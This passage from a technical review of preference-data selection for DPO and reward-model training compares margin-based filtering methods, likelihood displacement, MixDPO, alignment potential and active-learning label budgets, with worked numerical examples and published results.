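The gains from filtering may shrink as models grow. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the tenth of UltraFeedback chosen by BeeS, instead of the full dataset, raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.7% to 46.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the rate rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%, though the uncorrected win rate rose by about 3 points. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested a larger model, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

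AI judges also scored the chat responses in the main tests of all four methods. An AI judge may share a bias, such as one towards long answers, with the reward model used for filtering. In that case, BeeS would keep the pairs whose labels favour long answers, and the judge would score the resulting model highly. Filtering would then appear to have removed noise, even though some of the removed labels came from people with different tastes.

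Gao and colleagues set their threshold, keeping 50% of UltraFeedback, after seeing how models did on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. They then reported results on the same prompts, scored by a different judge. They also suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune the threshold. Tuning alone can't explain such a large gain, but the best threshold for those prompts may not suit other tasks.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer conversationally instead of in the form the test requires. Gao and colleagues also attribute the drop to the filter, because many of the pairs it removed were mathematical. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Llama-3-8B lost 6 points compared with DPO, while the Qwen and Gemma models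 lost less than 3.

A filter can change the mix of subjects without anyone noticing. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of a dataset and 80% of the mathematical pairs fall in the harder half. If a team drops that half, mathematics falls to 4% of what remains. The team could prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each subject, but the filter would still discard the harder mathematical pairs, from which a stronger model could learn most.

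## Evidence that small-margin pairs can help training

If filters discard pairs that a model could still learn from, training on small-margin pairs should sometimes work. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested this in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* by training on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They computed the margins with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training, using an earlier checkpoint as its reference. They then trained two other models on the selected pairs, a 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO.

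The table gives total scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | RewardBench, smallest 10% | RewardBench, random 10% | RewardBench, all pairs | AlpacaEval 2, smallest 10% | AlpacaEval 2, random 10% | AlpacaEval 2, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
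| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the small-margin pairs beat training on a random 10% of the data in all eight comparisons. The lead was 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models but only about 1 point after DPO, which is roughly the standard error of one such win rate. The four DPO leads are still some evidence because they are all in the same direction.

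The evidence that the subset beats the full dataset is weaker. Training on all the pairs gave a higher RewardBench total than training on the subset for three of the four datasets, and it also scored higher in an extra test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons (71.1 against 70.5). Qi and colleagues write that the subset beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but it did so on only 11 of the 20 reward-model scores in their main table. On Skywork, even the random 10% beat the full dataset after DPO, so part of the gain there came from training on fewer pairs.

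The totals also combine gains in some subjects with losses in others. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, the small-margin subset beat the random one by 12 points with SHP and 14 with Skywork. On reasoning, it did worse than the full dataset all four times and worse than the random subset three times. With Skywork, it scored 61 on reasoning, compared with 84 for the full dataset. Small-margin pairs may help a reward model learn fine distinctions in chat but leave out much of what it needs for reasoning.

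### Small margins or negative ones?

Qi and colleagues justify their method by arguing that a model learns most from pairs with margins near zero. The DPO update weights a pair with margin m by σ(−m), which is 0.5 at zero and shrinks as the margin grows. The weight is largest at zero only if negative margins are excluded, because it keeps rising below zero and approaches 1 for strongly negative margins. Qi and colleagues exclude negative margins from the argument because they mean that the model prefers the rejected response.

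The method ranks pairs by signed margin, smallest first, so it includes pairs with negative margins and places a pair at −3 before a pair at 0. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, found that an independent reward model contradicts a non-negligible share of the labels in most task categories. If the selecting model scores the rejected response higher in 15% of pairs, the 10% with the smallest margins are all pairs where it contradicts the label, and none are pairs it ranks correctly by a narrow margin.

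Qi and colleagues add that a prediction's entropy is highest when the margin is zero. That argument favours near ties, but it supports ranking pairs by absolute margin, which is a different method. The weights also come from the model that selects the pairs. In the language model being trained, every pair usually starts with a weight of 0.5.

Training on the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest margins gave a RewardBench total of 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the smallest 10%, 71.1 for the smallest 15% and 70.1 for the full dataset. Too little data is probably not the reason for the poor result at 5%, because that subset has about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% subset of UltraFeedback. Many of the lowest-ranked pairs may have wrong labels, and the pairs just above them may be more useful. Repeating the experiment with pairs ranked by absolute margin would test this.

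Length explains some, but not most, of the method's advantage. The selected pairs were longer than average, and choosing the longest 10% of Skywork gave a total of 73.0, compared with 71.9 for random pairs and 75.9 for small-margin pairs.

### When the loss is at fault

A correctly labeled pair can also do harm because of how DPO uses it. The DPO loss depends only on relative changes in probability, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect, called likelihood displacement, and where the lost probability goes.

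In the simplest experiment, a model had to answer whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". With a 1-billion-parameter model, the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose the most.

This can happen because a language model scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for the text so far by a vector for that word. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction from "Never" to "No", which also raises the score of any other word that lies further in that direction. Suppose one feature places "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and each training step adds a word's position to its score.

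| Word | Position | Probability at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 10% | 3% | Under 1% |
| No | −1 | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 29% | 76% |

During training, "No" goes from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to 63 times as likely, so the loss falls throughout, but the model usually says "Yes" by the end.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES. Let a be the sum of the model's internal vectors along the preferred response and b the same sum for the rejected one. Then

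CHES = a·b − a·a

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts that such pairs cause more displacement. To test this, models were trained with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits separating the responses nor the similarity of their final internal vectors predicted the effect.

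A safety experiment by Razin and colleagues distinguishes the effect of the DPO loss from the effect of label quality. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two of its responses to each request, and used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate on these requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Choosing at random between two refusals gave similar results, so better labels for those pairs wouldn't have solved the problem.

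Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the refusal rate from falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than 15% the rate fell again.

Likelihood displacement depends on how similar the two responses are, rather than on how ambiguous the preference between them is. The two sentences about Canberra are similar and ambiguous. The two plans for Rome are ambiguous but not very similar, so they should cause less displacement. Two long proofs that differ by one minus sign could cause a lot of it, although only one of them is correct. A filter based on quality margins would remove the Rome plans and keep the proofs. Reward models avoid the problem because they only score responses and have no probability to shift to a third response.

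### Imitating the preferred response

Pang and colleagues keep the small-margin pairs but train on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, measures closeness by the gap between the AI judges' ratings in UltraFeedback. It first applies DPO to the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from clearest to closest. On the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses ordinary supervised training to imitate the preferred response:

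loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(word t | prompt and earlier words)

Here T is the number of tokens (roughly, words) in the response. The rejected response doesn't appear in this loss, so training can't lower the preferred response's probability by pushing down a similar rejected one.

The table gives win rates in percent for MixDPO, DPO and a rerun of Selective DPO, which filters out pairs with a high held-out loss.

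| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.91 | 5.47 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 |

Compared with DPO, MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5 points but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard by almost 4. The improvement isn't general even across similar tests, since both benchmarks use an AI judge to score answers to open-ended requests.

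The gain also depends heavily on how many pairs the method reroutes. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 sends 18,653 pairs to supervised training and lowers the length-controlled win rate to 6.48%, below plain DPO. At a threshold of 1.5, which reroutes about half the dataset, the rate is 3.80%, almost the same as before preference training (3.73%). In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO trained on the closest pairs. The win rate was 8.72%, and the gain over DPO disappeared.

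The choice of margin matters too. When Pang and colleagues used a reward model's margin to choose which pairs to reroute, the win rate was 7.05%. They also used a lower learning rate in that run, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

Pang and colleagues' results with the DPO loss support filtering out close pairs. When they trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs, performance fell as the rating gap shrank. They also tried DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate fell from 10% before training to 6–8%, while Mistral-7B improved by about a point. Pang and colleagues therefore agree with proponents of filtering that DPO handles close pairs badly, but disagree about which loss to use on them.

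MixDPO also provides little evidence that the labels on close pairs are informative. Supervised training uses the label only to choose which response to imitate, and if the two are about equally good, a wrong choice does little harm. The benefit may come from imitating several thousand decent answers at the end of training, which Pang and colleagues say counteracts DPO's tendency towards long responses. More imitation isn't always better, since supervised training on all the preferred responses gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.27%. Imitating the rejected responses of the same 7,387 pairs instead would show whether the labels add anything.

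The rerun of Selective DPO reproduces only part of the original result. In the original study, both the raw and length-controlled win rates rose. In the rerun, the raw rate rose for both models, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly below DPO's. Longer responses could explain the difference between the two rates. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled rate of only 3.25%, against 19.53% for DPO. A gap that large suggests that training failed or that the settings didn't suit the model, so it is weak evidence about filtering in general.

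Another way to use close responses is to give them more weight. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts with several ranked responses to each prompt and trains the model to prefer the best one to all the others. A rejected response counts for more the closer its reward is to the best one's. In the basic form of the method, each extra point of reward multiplies a rejected response's weight by e, or about 2.7. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average margin between preferred and rejected responses was 89% larger than with other methods, but the model's own answers earned only similar rewards. The approach makes most sense when a high-scoring response is known to be unacceptable, such as a polite answer that includes dangerous instructions, and less sense when the two responses are equally good.

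### Pairs that are clear to the judge but not to the model

Huang and colleagues propose a score that uses both margins. The two should be equal at the optimum of training, so the difference between them measures how much the model has left to learn from a pair:

gap = external margin − implicit margin

Both margins are signed here, with the preferred response first. This gap is unreliable when the reward model that labelled the pair is wrong, as in the example with margins of 6.2 and −5.5. The prompt contains a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, a film summary that doesn't include the answer, and an instruction to reply "No answer" in such cases, but the reward model preferred a response that gave an answer. The gap is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, about seven times the average, so the rule would treat this mislabelled pair as excellent training data.

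Huang and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each margin first:

alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

The Zulu pair now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. The table compares the two scores for this pair, two other pairs from the paper, and two invented pairs.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Gap with signs | Alignment potential |
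|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the judge, close for the model (invented) | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Clear to both, and they agree | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clear to both, and they disagree (Zulu) | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Close for both | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Close for the judge, clear to the model (invented) | 0.5 | 5.0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

A pair scores well if its external margin is large and its implicit margin is small. The Python pair would qualify if a strong judge clearly preferred the dictionary version and the language model's implicit margin were near zero. The Canberra and Rome pairs would not, because a good judge would rate the two responses in each pair similarly. The rule therefore selects pairs that seem ambiguous because the model hasn't learned a distinction, and avoids real ties.

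Because the score uses absolute values, a pair also scores low when the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, even though training on that pair would correct a serious mistake. Huang and colleagues accept losing such pairs to avoid wrong labels. As a check, they had GPT-4 relabel 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs chosen by each score. Its labels matched the reward model's more often for the pairs chosen by alignment potential.

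A preliminary experiment trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the top 40% of pairs (about 24,000) as ranked by different metrics. Compared with choosing 40% at random, choosing pairs by alignment potential raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Choosing pairs with large external margins or small implicit margins also helped, but less.

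Huang and colleagues measured the implicit margin as the difference in average log-probability per word between the two responses, without a reference model, because DPO's usual margin is zero before training. They also rescaled both margins and set a weight to balance them. A team that copies the formula has to choose that weight, and a poor choice would make the score depend almost entirely on one margin.

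Their theory supports the signed gap more directly than the final score. They prove that, in a simplified setting, choosing the pair with the largest difference between its signed margins reaches the same error in less than half as many steps as random choice. The proof assumes that the external rewards are correct, which would make the Zulu pair one of the best to train on. The support for using absolute values therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

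An outside test partly confirms the method. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied disagreement between annotators) compared several selection rules on UltraFeedback. The table gives each trained model's AlpacaEval win rate against the same model before preference training.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
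|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Reward-model filter | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Middle range (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.1% | 71.5% |

Selecting pairs by alignment potential worked better than training on the full dataset for both models. It beat a simple reward-model filter only for Qwen3-8B, so subtracting the implicit margin doesn't always help.

The middle-range rule comes from measuring each pair's influence, which is how closely its training update matches the update that would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third worsened predictions on test pairs. The highest third helped at first, but the test loss later rose, which suggests overfitting. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. Computing influence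 takes a lot of compute, so the final method approximates it by keeping pairs in the middle range of two scores that take less, one of which is the signed implicit margin. It therefore discards many of the pairs that the method of Qi and colleagues would select.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "margin" for quite different measurements.

| Study | Margin and its sign | Model that supplies it | Pairs the method favours | Share kept | Evaluation |
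|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Implicit, signed (through held-out loss) | Copies of the model to be trained | Large positive margins | 50% of UltraFeedback | AI judge |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit, both signed | Reward model and a small DPO model | Large positive margins | Often 10% or less | AI judge |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit, signed | A different model, already aligned | Smallest margins, including negative ones | 10% | RewardBench and AI judge |
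| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap, never negative | AI judges that rated the responses | DPO for clear pairs, imitation for close ones | 100% | AI judge |
| Huang and colleagues | External and implicit, both absolute | Reward model and the model to be trained | Large external, small implicit margins | 40% | AI judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit, signed | The model to be trained, after a short warm-up | Middle of the range | 50–64% | AI judge |

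Some of the contradictions disappear when the different kinds of margin are considered separately. Choosing pairs with large external margins is compatible with choosing pairs with small implicit ones, because a pair can have both. Under DPO, the results of Pang and colleagues also agree with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that pairs with near-zero margins did worse than random pairs for both main kinds of margin. These two studies differ over whether to drop close pairs or learn from them in another way.

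The sign of the margin explains part of the conflict over Selective DPO. The method ranks contradicted pairs as the hardest, so near ties may not have caused the 9.4% fall in win rates that Gao and colleagues found when they trained on the hardest pairs. Alignment potential also gives contradicted pairs low scores, so selecting pairs by it can help by removing doubtful labels while keeping pairs that the model scores as close.

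The value of small-margin pairs also depends on what the trained model is for. Qi and colleagues found that these pairs had a clearer advantage over random pairs in reward modelling than in DPO, and likelihood displacement affects only DPO. This fits the earlier finding from ActiveUltraFeedback that reward models and policies need different pairs.

Subset size and evaluation account for other differences in the results. A rule that keeps 10% of the data is more likely to leave out most of a subject than one that keeps half, as the reasoning scores suggest. A method that makes responses longer can improve the raw win rate but show no benefit after a correction for length. Comparisons with other methods may also be unfair. Qi and colleagues' method beat Selective DPO in their tests, but they describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas the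 original uses held-out loss. They also kept only 10% of the data instead of half.

The sharpest remaining contradiction is about negative margins. Deng and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback did far worse with pairs that had strongly negative implicit margins than with random pairs. Qi and colleagues trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the lowest signed implicit margins and did slightly better than with random pairs. Both studies computed the margins with a separate model, so that doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Qi and colleagues' selecting model agreed with nearly all the labels, in which case the lowest tenth would be mostly near ties. Counting the negative margins in that subset would test this explanation.

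Researchers also disagree about whether the same pairs suit every model. Qi and colleagues used three different models to select Skywork pairs, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9 and 75.9. They infer that mostly the same pairs are difficult for different models. Zhang and colleagues compared the selected pairs directly and found that the overlap varied, with more overlap between models of the same family. Both results could be true, because different subsets can produce equally good reward models. For the same reason, similar scores are weak evidence that the models selected the same pairs.

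It is also unclear whether filtering or imitation is the better remedy for likelihood displacement. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term to DPO prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusals more. On UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that neither remedy beat plain DPO's length-controlled rate of 9.37%. Filtering by CHES gave 8.13% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.16% when they kept half, and adding an imitation term for every pair gave 4.25%. Displacement may be a smaller problem on UltraFeedback, because it contains responses from many models, while the refusal data consisted mostly of pairs of similar responses from one model. A team could check this by measuring during training whether its preferred responses are losing probability, and what the model generates instead.

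## Putting the steps together in one pipeline

Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled pairs and can pay people for 2,000 judgments. It wants to train a reward model and use DPO to train a policy. Experiments support some of the steps in this example much better than others.

| Use of the judgments | Number | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 300 | Statistical theory; the size is a compromise |
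| Random starting set | 500 | Common in experiments; the size is a guess |
| Pairs with high reducible uncertainty and a difference in substance | 800 | Experiments support ensemble disagreement combined with varied prompts; the check for substance is inference |
| Second opinions | 400 | Mostly inference from theory and simulations |

The team starts by drawing 800 pairs at random and collecting one label for each. It sets 300 aside as a test set. It trains a first ensemble of reward models on the other 500, because disagreements within a barely trained ensemble are mostly noise.

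The ensemble then scores the remaining 9,200 pairs, and the team buys 800 labels in four rounds of 200, retraining after each round. Its acquisition rule adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts to the BALD score, as BAL-PM does. The team uses embedding distance to skip near-duplicates such as the two Canberra sentences, except in mathematics and code, where one character can decide which response is right. The team samples pairs with probabilities that rise with their scores. Every eligible pair keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have in a uniform draw, so the team can later correct for biased selection.

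Of the 400 second opinions, 100 go to test pairs. If the two annotators disagree on 30 of these, even a perfect reward model would match only about 70–82% of single labels. The limit is 70% if 60 of the pairs are exact ties and annotators are unanimous on the rest, and about 82% if every pair splits about 82–18. A reward model with 70% accuracy may therefore have little room to improve.

### Where each labelled pair goes

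The team uses the other 300 second opinions on training pairs. To choose the pairs, it rescores all 1,300 with models that weren't trained on them, as Selective DPO does. Suppose 200 pairs still score near even and 100 have labels that the scores contradict, while the other 1,000 show no strong conflict between model and label.

Suppose also that half of the 200 near-even pairs are exact ties, and that in each of the other pairs, 95% of annotators would prefer the same response. The two annotators will then agree on about 140 pairs and split on about 60. About 64% of the pairs they agree on will have a clear winner, and about 84% of the pairs they split on will be ties, so a split is stronger evidence of a tie than agreement is of a clear winner.

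Suppose half the labels on the contradicted pairs are wrong and the second annotator is right 90% of the time. The second annotator will then confirm about 50 labels and reject about 50. The confirmed labels are especially valuable because most of them correct a confident mistake by the model.

Reversing labels that a reward model contradicts, without checking them another way, is risky unless the reward model is very good. Liu and colleagues had people check labels that different reward models would reverse. People agreed with 57% and 61% of the reversals from two older reward models, and with 92% of those from the team's own two models combined, one of which was trained only on human-verified labels.

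| Result | Pairs | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no strong conflict | 1,000 | Train on the label | Use if a separate judge's scores show a clear gap |
| Near even, annotators agree | 140 | Train on the label | Use if a separate judge's scores show a clear gap |
| Near even, annotators split | 60 | Train on a 50–50 soft label | Leave out |
| Contradicted, label confirmed | 50 | Train on the label | Use if the difference is clear to people |
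| Contradicted, label rejected | 50 | Reverse factual errors, otherwise use a soft label | Use only the corrected factual errors |

The reward model receives almost all the pairs because it has to score many kinds of responses. DPO receives only clear pairs, because small gaps gave poor results in most of the DPO experiments and similar responses can cause likelihood displacement. Experiments support this division, though most of them used AI judges. The exact treatment of split and rejected labels is an inference.

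The DPO set may contain only a few hundred pairs. To enlarge it, the team can use the finished reward model to label the 8,400 pairs that nobody has judged and add those with the largest margins. Any bias in the reward model then passes to the policy, so people should check a sample first.

### How one score can waste 560 labels

The pipeline can discard most of the labels it buys if it uses the same margin score to choose which pairs to label and which to drop. Suppose the team buys labels for the 800 pairs with the smallest margins, then drops every pair below a threshold on the same score. If 70% of the 800 fall below it, the filter discards 560 labels and leaves 240.

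Those 560 labels are 28% of the whole budget, and each surviving label has cost 3.3 times as much as planned. If only 20% of the pool falls below the threshold, labeling 800 randomly chosen pairs would have left 640 labels for training, more than twice as many as active learning did.

To avoid this conflict, the team can use different scores for the two decisions, buying labels where the ensemble disagrees and filtering by a separate judge's rating. The filter shouldn't use the ensemble's average prediction, which is near 0.5 for many of the pairs the acquisition rule selects. Alignment potential also avoids the conflict, since it favours pairs whose responses the external scorer rates far apart and the model in training rates close together.

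The team should also rescore the pairs after retraining, using models that didn't train on the pairs being scored. Otherwise, a wrong label could help its own pair pass the filter. If the model learned from the 800 labels, many of the 560 pairs will no longer look close. For example, 360 might rise above the threshold while 200 stay below it. If hardly any rise above it, the uncertainty may be irreducible, or the model may be too weak to learn the distinction.

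The team could relabel the last 200 pairs before dropping any. If annotators agree on 140 of them, only 60 remain as candidates for removal, and the team can still use those to train the reward model with soft labels. But this takes 200 judgments to recover 140 pairs. With thousands of unlabelled pairs still available, it might be better to relabel a random 50, estimate how often annotators disagree, and use the other 150 judgments on new pairs.

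### Correcting for an unrepresentative sample

Actively chosen pairs aren't representative of the pool they came from, so averages over them are biased. For example, if a fifth of the pool is hard for the reward model but four fifths of the 800 chosen pairs are, a simple average over the chosen pairs gives hard pairs four times the weight they have in the pool.

| Group | Share of pool | Share of chosen pairs | Average loss | Weight |
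|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 20% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Easy pairs | 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 4 |

The average loss is 0.38 over the whole pool but 0.61 over the selected pairs. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each group by its share of the pool divided by its share of the sample, which brings the average back to 0.38.

The correction increases variance. The 160 easy pairs now carry 80% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can shift the result. If losses vary equally within the two groups, the weighted average is only about as precise as an average over 246 random pairs.

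Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give a weight for pairs that a team draws one at a time without replacement. If N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels to buy, and q the probability of drawing a particular pair at step m, its weight is

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

Under uniform random choice, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With N = 9,200 and M = 800, the first pair drawn has a weight of 0.18 if its probability was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.2 if it was a tenth. The minimum probability in the team's acquisition rule therefore keeps all the weights at about 10 or below.

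A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs gives the others no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The same applies to the near-duplicates the team skips, so its weighted averages describe only the rest of the pool.

Weighting doesn't always increase the variance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing each example is proportional to its loss, the weighted estimate equals the pool's average loss exactly. In the example, this means sampling hard pairs at about 2.3 times the rate of easy ones, but the team samples them at 16 times the rate. Nobody knows the losses before buying the labels, but the result suggests that with a milder preference for hard pairs, the weights would add less variance.

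Removing the bias can also make a trained model slightly worse. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, weighting improved linear regression but gave similar or slightly worse results for neural networks that classified images. They explain that overfitting makes the training loss too low and choosing hard examples makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel until weighting removes the second one.

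None of these experiments used preference pairs. By analogy, weights are worth trying if the team trains only a linear layer on frozen embeddings, but they are a poor default for fine-tuning a whole language model. Weights are more useful for estimating averages, such as how often annotators disagree across the pool. For the main test, a random sample is still simpler, and *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that a weighted sample differs from a random one even when the weights are exactly right.

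### What documented pipelines do with close pairs

As language models improve, their responses become harder to tell apart. Meta collected the comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 batches, and the share that annotators rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply over time. The researchers kept these near ties and changed the reward model's loss to

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the stronger of two versions, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near ties, so the loss required a larger lead where annotators had a stronger preference. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on near ties barely changed (54.5% to 54.3%). Average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

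*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stricter approach for the next generation. The researchers filtered out pairs with similar responses and trained the reward model without the extra margin. The report also shows a risk of strict filtering, though for code examples used in supervised training. At first, the researchers kept only examples with perfect scores for correctness and style. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this filter removed too many difficult prompts. The researchers then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which preserved quality and difficulty.

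The Skywork pipeline of Liu and colleagues comes closest to the worked example, because it searches for pairs that are hard for its reward model and has AI judges recheck contradicted labels. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an early version of the data, with and without human labels to guide the filtering.

| Training data | Starting data | After eight rounds |
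|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, discarded labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, discarded labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing discarded labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, which supports having people check contradicted labels before reversing them. In a test on one round, annotators who followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for annotators who had only the conversation and the two responses. Spending on better tools may therefore help more with hard pairs than spending on extra votes.

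*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented language models, describes almost the opposite way of choosing pairs. Following the Delta Learning Hypothesis, the team built part of the DPO data by always labeling a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The team also tried to update an older method in which an AI judge compares responses from many models. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks during development.

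| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, before DPO | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Better judge and newer response models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-against-small pairs together | 60.4 |

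Using better models alone did not improve results, probably because nearly all their responses were good and the pairs had little contrast. Results improved after the team deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Combining the two sources helped more than using either alone, so variety still mattered.

Large gaps in quality also came with large gaps in length. In a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat data, the Olmo team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model did better after the later reinforcement learning stage.

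Copying the large-against-small rule alone may give disappointing results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares data from single pairs of models with a more varied preference dataset. The varied dataset raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, while data from single pairs raised it by an average of 0.6 points across five pairs. The pairing of 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, the same sizes as in *Olmo 3*, added only 0.2 points. The trained model is small, but the result agrees with DeltaQwen's poor performance for reward models.

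Some recent filters are far stricter than the one in the worked example. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) keeps only pairs on which several evaluators agree, about 3.5% of the candidates. The selected pairs still covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, against 187 for a random subset of the same size. But training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them slightly lowered its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, from 7.85 to 7.80. Ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs lowered it to 7.55. In this test, the filter limited the damage from preference training but didn't improve the model. Discarding 96% of the pairs is practical only when candidates and judgments are easy to get.

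These pipelines fit the division in the worked example. Skywork looks for difficult pairs to train a reward model, while the Olmo team creates clear contrasts to train a policy. But this doesn't show that the division is necessary, because the two projects also differ in their data, models and goals.

### Checks on the result

The first check is to compare the selection method with random selection at equal cost. *LIONs* (2024) tested several filters for DPO data, and only one, which removed pairs with small score gaps, was competitive with random selection on both benchmarks. A dataset ten times larger beat all of them. The Olmo team also used nearly uniform sampling of prompts as its baseline. Its hand-designed mixtures eventually did better, but intuition was a poor guide to designing them. For example, adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code.

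An equal-cost comparison of active and random selection has to include computing. Liu and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a guided AI label. At those prices, 800 human labels cost $400, so if active selection uses another $100 of computing, the random baseline should get 1,000 labels. With AI labels, the same $100 would buy the baseline 2,000 more, which makes active selection much harder to justify, especially if it is as slow as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues.

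The worked example doesn't yet include this comparison. To add it, the team could choose 200 of the 800 pairs at random, then train one reward model on the starting set plus these 200 labeled pairs and another on the starting set plus 200 actively chosen ones. Both sets of 200 remain useful for the final model.

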